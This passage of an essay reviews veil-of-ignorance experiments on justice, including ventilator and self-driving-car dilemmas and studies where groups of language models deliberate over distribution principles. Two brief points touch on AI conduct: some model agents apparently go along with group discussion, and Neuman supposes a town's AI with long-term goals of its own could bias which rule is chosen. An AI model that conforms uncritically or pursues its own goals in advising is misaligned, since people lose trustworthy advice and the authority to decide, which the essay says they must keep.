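Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later applied the two-stage method to ventilators, in online studies of 414 and 1,276 people during the pandemic. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Older participants in the control group tended to oppose giving it to the younger patient, while those who first imagined an even chance of being either patient tended to favour it.

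The researchers call this the utilitarian answer because it saves 55 years of life instead of 15, but maximin may lead to it too. If one compares whole lives, the worst outcome is dying at 25 under "first come, first served" and dying at 65 if the younger patient gets the ventilator, so Rawls's rule would also choose the younger patient. The study is therefore good evidence that the veil reduces selfish bias, but no evidence about whether Harsanyi or Rawls was right.

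### A car with a third option

An experiment must include an option that raises the minimum but lowers the average to distinguish Harsanyi's rule from Rawls's. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) included such an option in a study of 239 Italians, mostly young adults. A car with one passenger is about to hit three pedestrians and can make one of three manoeuvres. The participants saw the chances of survival but not the names of the rules. The averages and minimums below follow from those chances.

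| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger first | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Save the most | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% | 1% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% | 38% |

The maximin manoeuvre, which follows the same idea as Leben's collision rule, lowers average survival by 22.5 percentage points. Each participant faced the choice three times. First, the table didn't show who had which chance of survival, which the researchers meant to resemble Rawls's veil. Then it showed everyone's role except the participant's own, as a version of Harsanyi's. Finally, the participant learned her own role, either the passenger or the first pedestrian.

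| What the participant knew | Passenger first | Save the most | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's role | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| Everyone's role but her own | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| That she was the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| That she was a pedestrian | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Bruno and colleagues expected maximin to do better behind the "Rawlsian" veil and saving the most to do better behind the "Harsanyian" one, but they found the opposite. They suggest that adding roles to the bare numbers made people more inclined to share the danger.

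A simpler explanation is that neither veil matched Rawls's, because both gave participants exact chances of survival and so every reason to use them. Order also matters, since every participant saw the version without roles first, and Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that the effect seems to depend on the order in which people learn things. The size of the vote for maximin is harder to explain away. Between a third and two fifths of participants accepted a much lower average chance of survival to avoid leaving anyone with a 1 per cent chance.

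The instructions were also ambiguous. The researchers told people that they had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, which could mean a one in four chance of being each person or a one in two chance of being the passenger. On the first reading, a selfish participant should choose to save the most people, which gives her a 74.5 per cent chance of survival. On the second, she should put the passenger first, which gives her a 66 per cent chance, against 50 for saving the most people and 49 for maximin. Hardly anyone put the passenger first, so the participants either took the first reading or were not thinking only of themselves.

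### Groups of language models

Deck and colleagues replaced Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students with language models. Groups of five agents, told to behave like college students, ranked the same principles, played the practice rounds for an imaginary bank balance and then tried to agree on one principle. They spoke in turn for up to ten rounds and voted by secret ballot. In the main run, with three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, 29 of 33 groups agreed on the highest average with a floor.

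The researchers then varied the models, using three from Chinese companies and three from American ones. Separately, they used only the Gemini models and varied the language of the agents' instructions. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

| Who chose | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limit on inequality | No agreement | All groups |
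|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini, main run | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini in English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini in Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Gemini in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

With the Chinese models, groups agreed on maximin almost as often as on the floor. In Spanish, nearly half the groups failed to agree. The floor was still the most common agreement in every row, but testing only one model in one language would not have shown how much the result could vary. The comparison between Chinese and US models is also weak evidence, since each group has only three models and any one of them may account for most of the difference.

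The Gemini groups' agreement with the students is also weak evidence that the models reason about justice as students do. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study is famous, so its result may well have been in the models' training data. The agents had no real money at stake and would never have to live under what they chose. They also converged more strongly on the group's choice than the students did, which suggests that some of them were going along with the discussion.

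### Letting a model do the impartial reasoning

People cannot really forget who they are, but a language model has no class, sex or childhood of its own. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes to use this difference. Rawls's veil takes away the chooser's identity, but Neuman suggests that a model might become impartial by combining many identities, since it has learned from the writing of rich and poor, majorities and minorities, without belonging to any of these groups. He calls the result a "view from everywhere".

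The obvious objection is that a model's training material is not a fair sample of humanity. Affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more text, much of it in English, and companies then train the model to give answers their raters like. Neuman accepts this. A model that sounds impartial may be averaging its sources or repeating the polite language its developers rewarded. He also points out that correcting the balance would require somebody to decide whose voices should count for more, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

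He proposes tests that could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could describe imaginary peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with given incomes, population sizes and risks, and see whether a model's verdict changes when familiar names such as "rich" or "Black" replace the invented ones. They could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that applied Rawls's principles would still help whoever was worst off.

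Deck and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the proposal, because an impartial judgment about income should not depend on whether the instructions are in Spanish or English. Neuman also warns that a model's lack of personal interests may not last. If the town's AI system had long-term goals of its own, the operating rule would affect what it could do, so it would no longer be a neutral adviser on which rule to choose. He concludes that models can compare principles and find inconsistencies, but the people affected by a decision must keep the authority to make it.

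### Why the results differ

The experiments with people differ in three ways that matter here.

| Choice | Options | Odds | At stake | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing income | Minimum, average, average with a floor, average with a limit on inequality | Partly known | A few dollars | Average with a floor |
| AI assistant | Help the worst-off or collect the most | Random place among four | £1.50 at most | Help the worst-off |
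| Car and nine pedestrians | Swerve or stay | Nine in ten and one in ten | Imaginary lives | More support for saving the nine |
| Car with three manoeuvres | Passenger first, save the most, maximin | Exact chances of survival | Imaginary lives | Save the most, then maximin |

The students and the players of the tree game chose differently because they were offered different options. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a floor, and they say that future work should. A moderately cautious person who would prefer a floor may well choose the minimum if the only alternative is the average. In the town, a party with a risk aversion of 2 chooses aggregation with a floor from the full list, but fixed principles if the floor is missing. The same people could therefore have produced both results.

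Knowing the odds affects people's choices less than the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls might suggest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer withheld the most information, since their groups did not know the incomes they were choosing between, and only one group in 34 chose maximin. Bruno and colleagues gave exact figures and found far more support for maximin. But no experiment has asked people to choose with no idea of the probabilities, which is the condition Rawls assumed.

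The stakes probably matter most. Rawls later thought it crucial that the worst outcome be a life nobody could accept, and the money experiments don't meet that condition, since losing a dollar is not that bad. People who help the worst-off at such low stakes are more likely to be acting from fairness than from fear. In the dilemmas about lives, the worst outcome is as bad as possible, but it is usually equally bad under every option. When Bruno and colleagues offered a manoeuvre that improved the worst position, many people chose it.

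### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments offered a rule that protects a right regardless of the consequences. Trees, dollars and chances of survival can all be traded against each other. A player in the tree game could decide whom the assistant helped, but could not forbid it to take trees from someone else's field. The footbridge case comes closest, because people who refuse to push the man may think he has a right not to be used in this way. But they are judging one act rather than choosing the rule an AI will follow in every case.

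The experiments also leave out catastrophe. In each one somebody does well, and no option carries a risk that the whole group loses everything. Researchers could easily add such a risk. Suppose one rule pays each member of a group $10 and another pays $8, but the first carries a risk that a single draw wipes out everyone's pay. Somebody who cares only about her expected pay should accept the first rule until that risk passes 20 per cent. Comparing people's choices here with their choices when each member faces a separate draw would show whether they mind losing together. But how people treat the loss of $10 is a poor guide to what they would think about extinction.

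The participants were also a narrow group, mostly students or people who take online surveys in a few countries. The assistant in Weidinger and colleagues' study gathers trees, and it has little in common with a system that decides whose home the police search. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, they say they would like to see whether their results hold for other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures.

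### What popular choice can show

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings give further support to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Their inference from what people choose to what is right assumes that people's judgments are more trustworthy after they have thought impartially than before. That assumption is plausible, and Rawls held something like it. But if it is true, the tree game also supports giving priority to the worst-off. The experiments can't support both conclusions unless some difference between the situations justifies treating them differently.

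The instructions also build in most of Harsanyi's premises by telling people to be selfish and giving them an equal chance of being each person, so people who follow the instructions and do the arithmetic will reach his conclusion. Their later moral judgments show that they found this way of thinking relevant, but not that it is right, so somebody who doubts the equal-chance assumption has no new reason to accept it. Deck and colleagues point out that researchers often treat agreement with human opinion as proof of ethical adequacy, although no survey of what people think can establish what they ought to think.

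People's choices are better evidence on the factual questions that the two arguments depend on. Rawls thought people would resent a principle that sacrificed them for a larger total, and seven in ten of the players who chose the total behind the veil abandoned it once it worked against them. He also thought a veil could free people from bias, and the older participants in the ventilator studies changed their answers when they imagined being either patient. A town that wanted its 90 to consider the position of its 10 would have some reason to try the veil exercise.

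It would still have to decide how to use the answers. If it adopted whichever rule most residents chose from behind an imaginary veil, it would be adding up preferences again, this time about rules. Suppose that 60 per cent chose fixed principles. The 10 would be protected, but their protection would depend on the survey result, and they could lose it if only 45 per cent chose fixed principles the next time.
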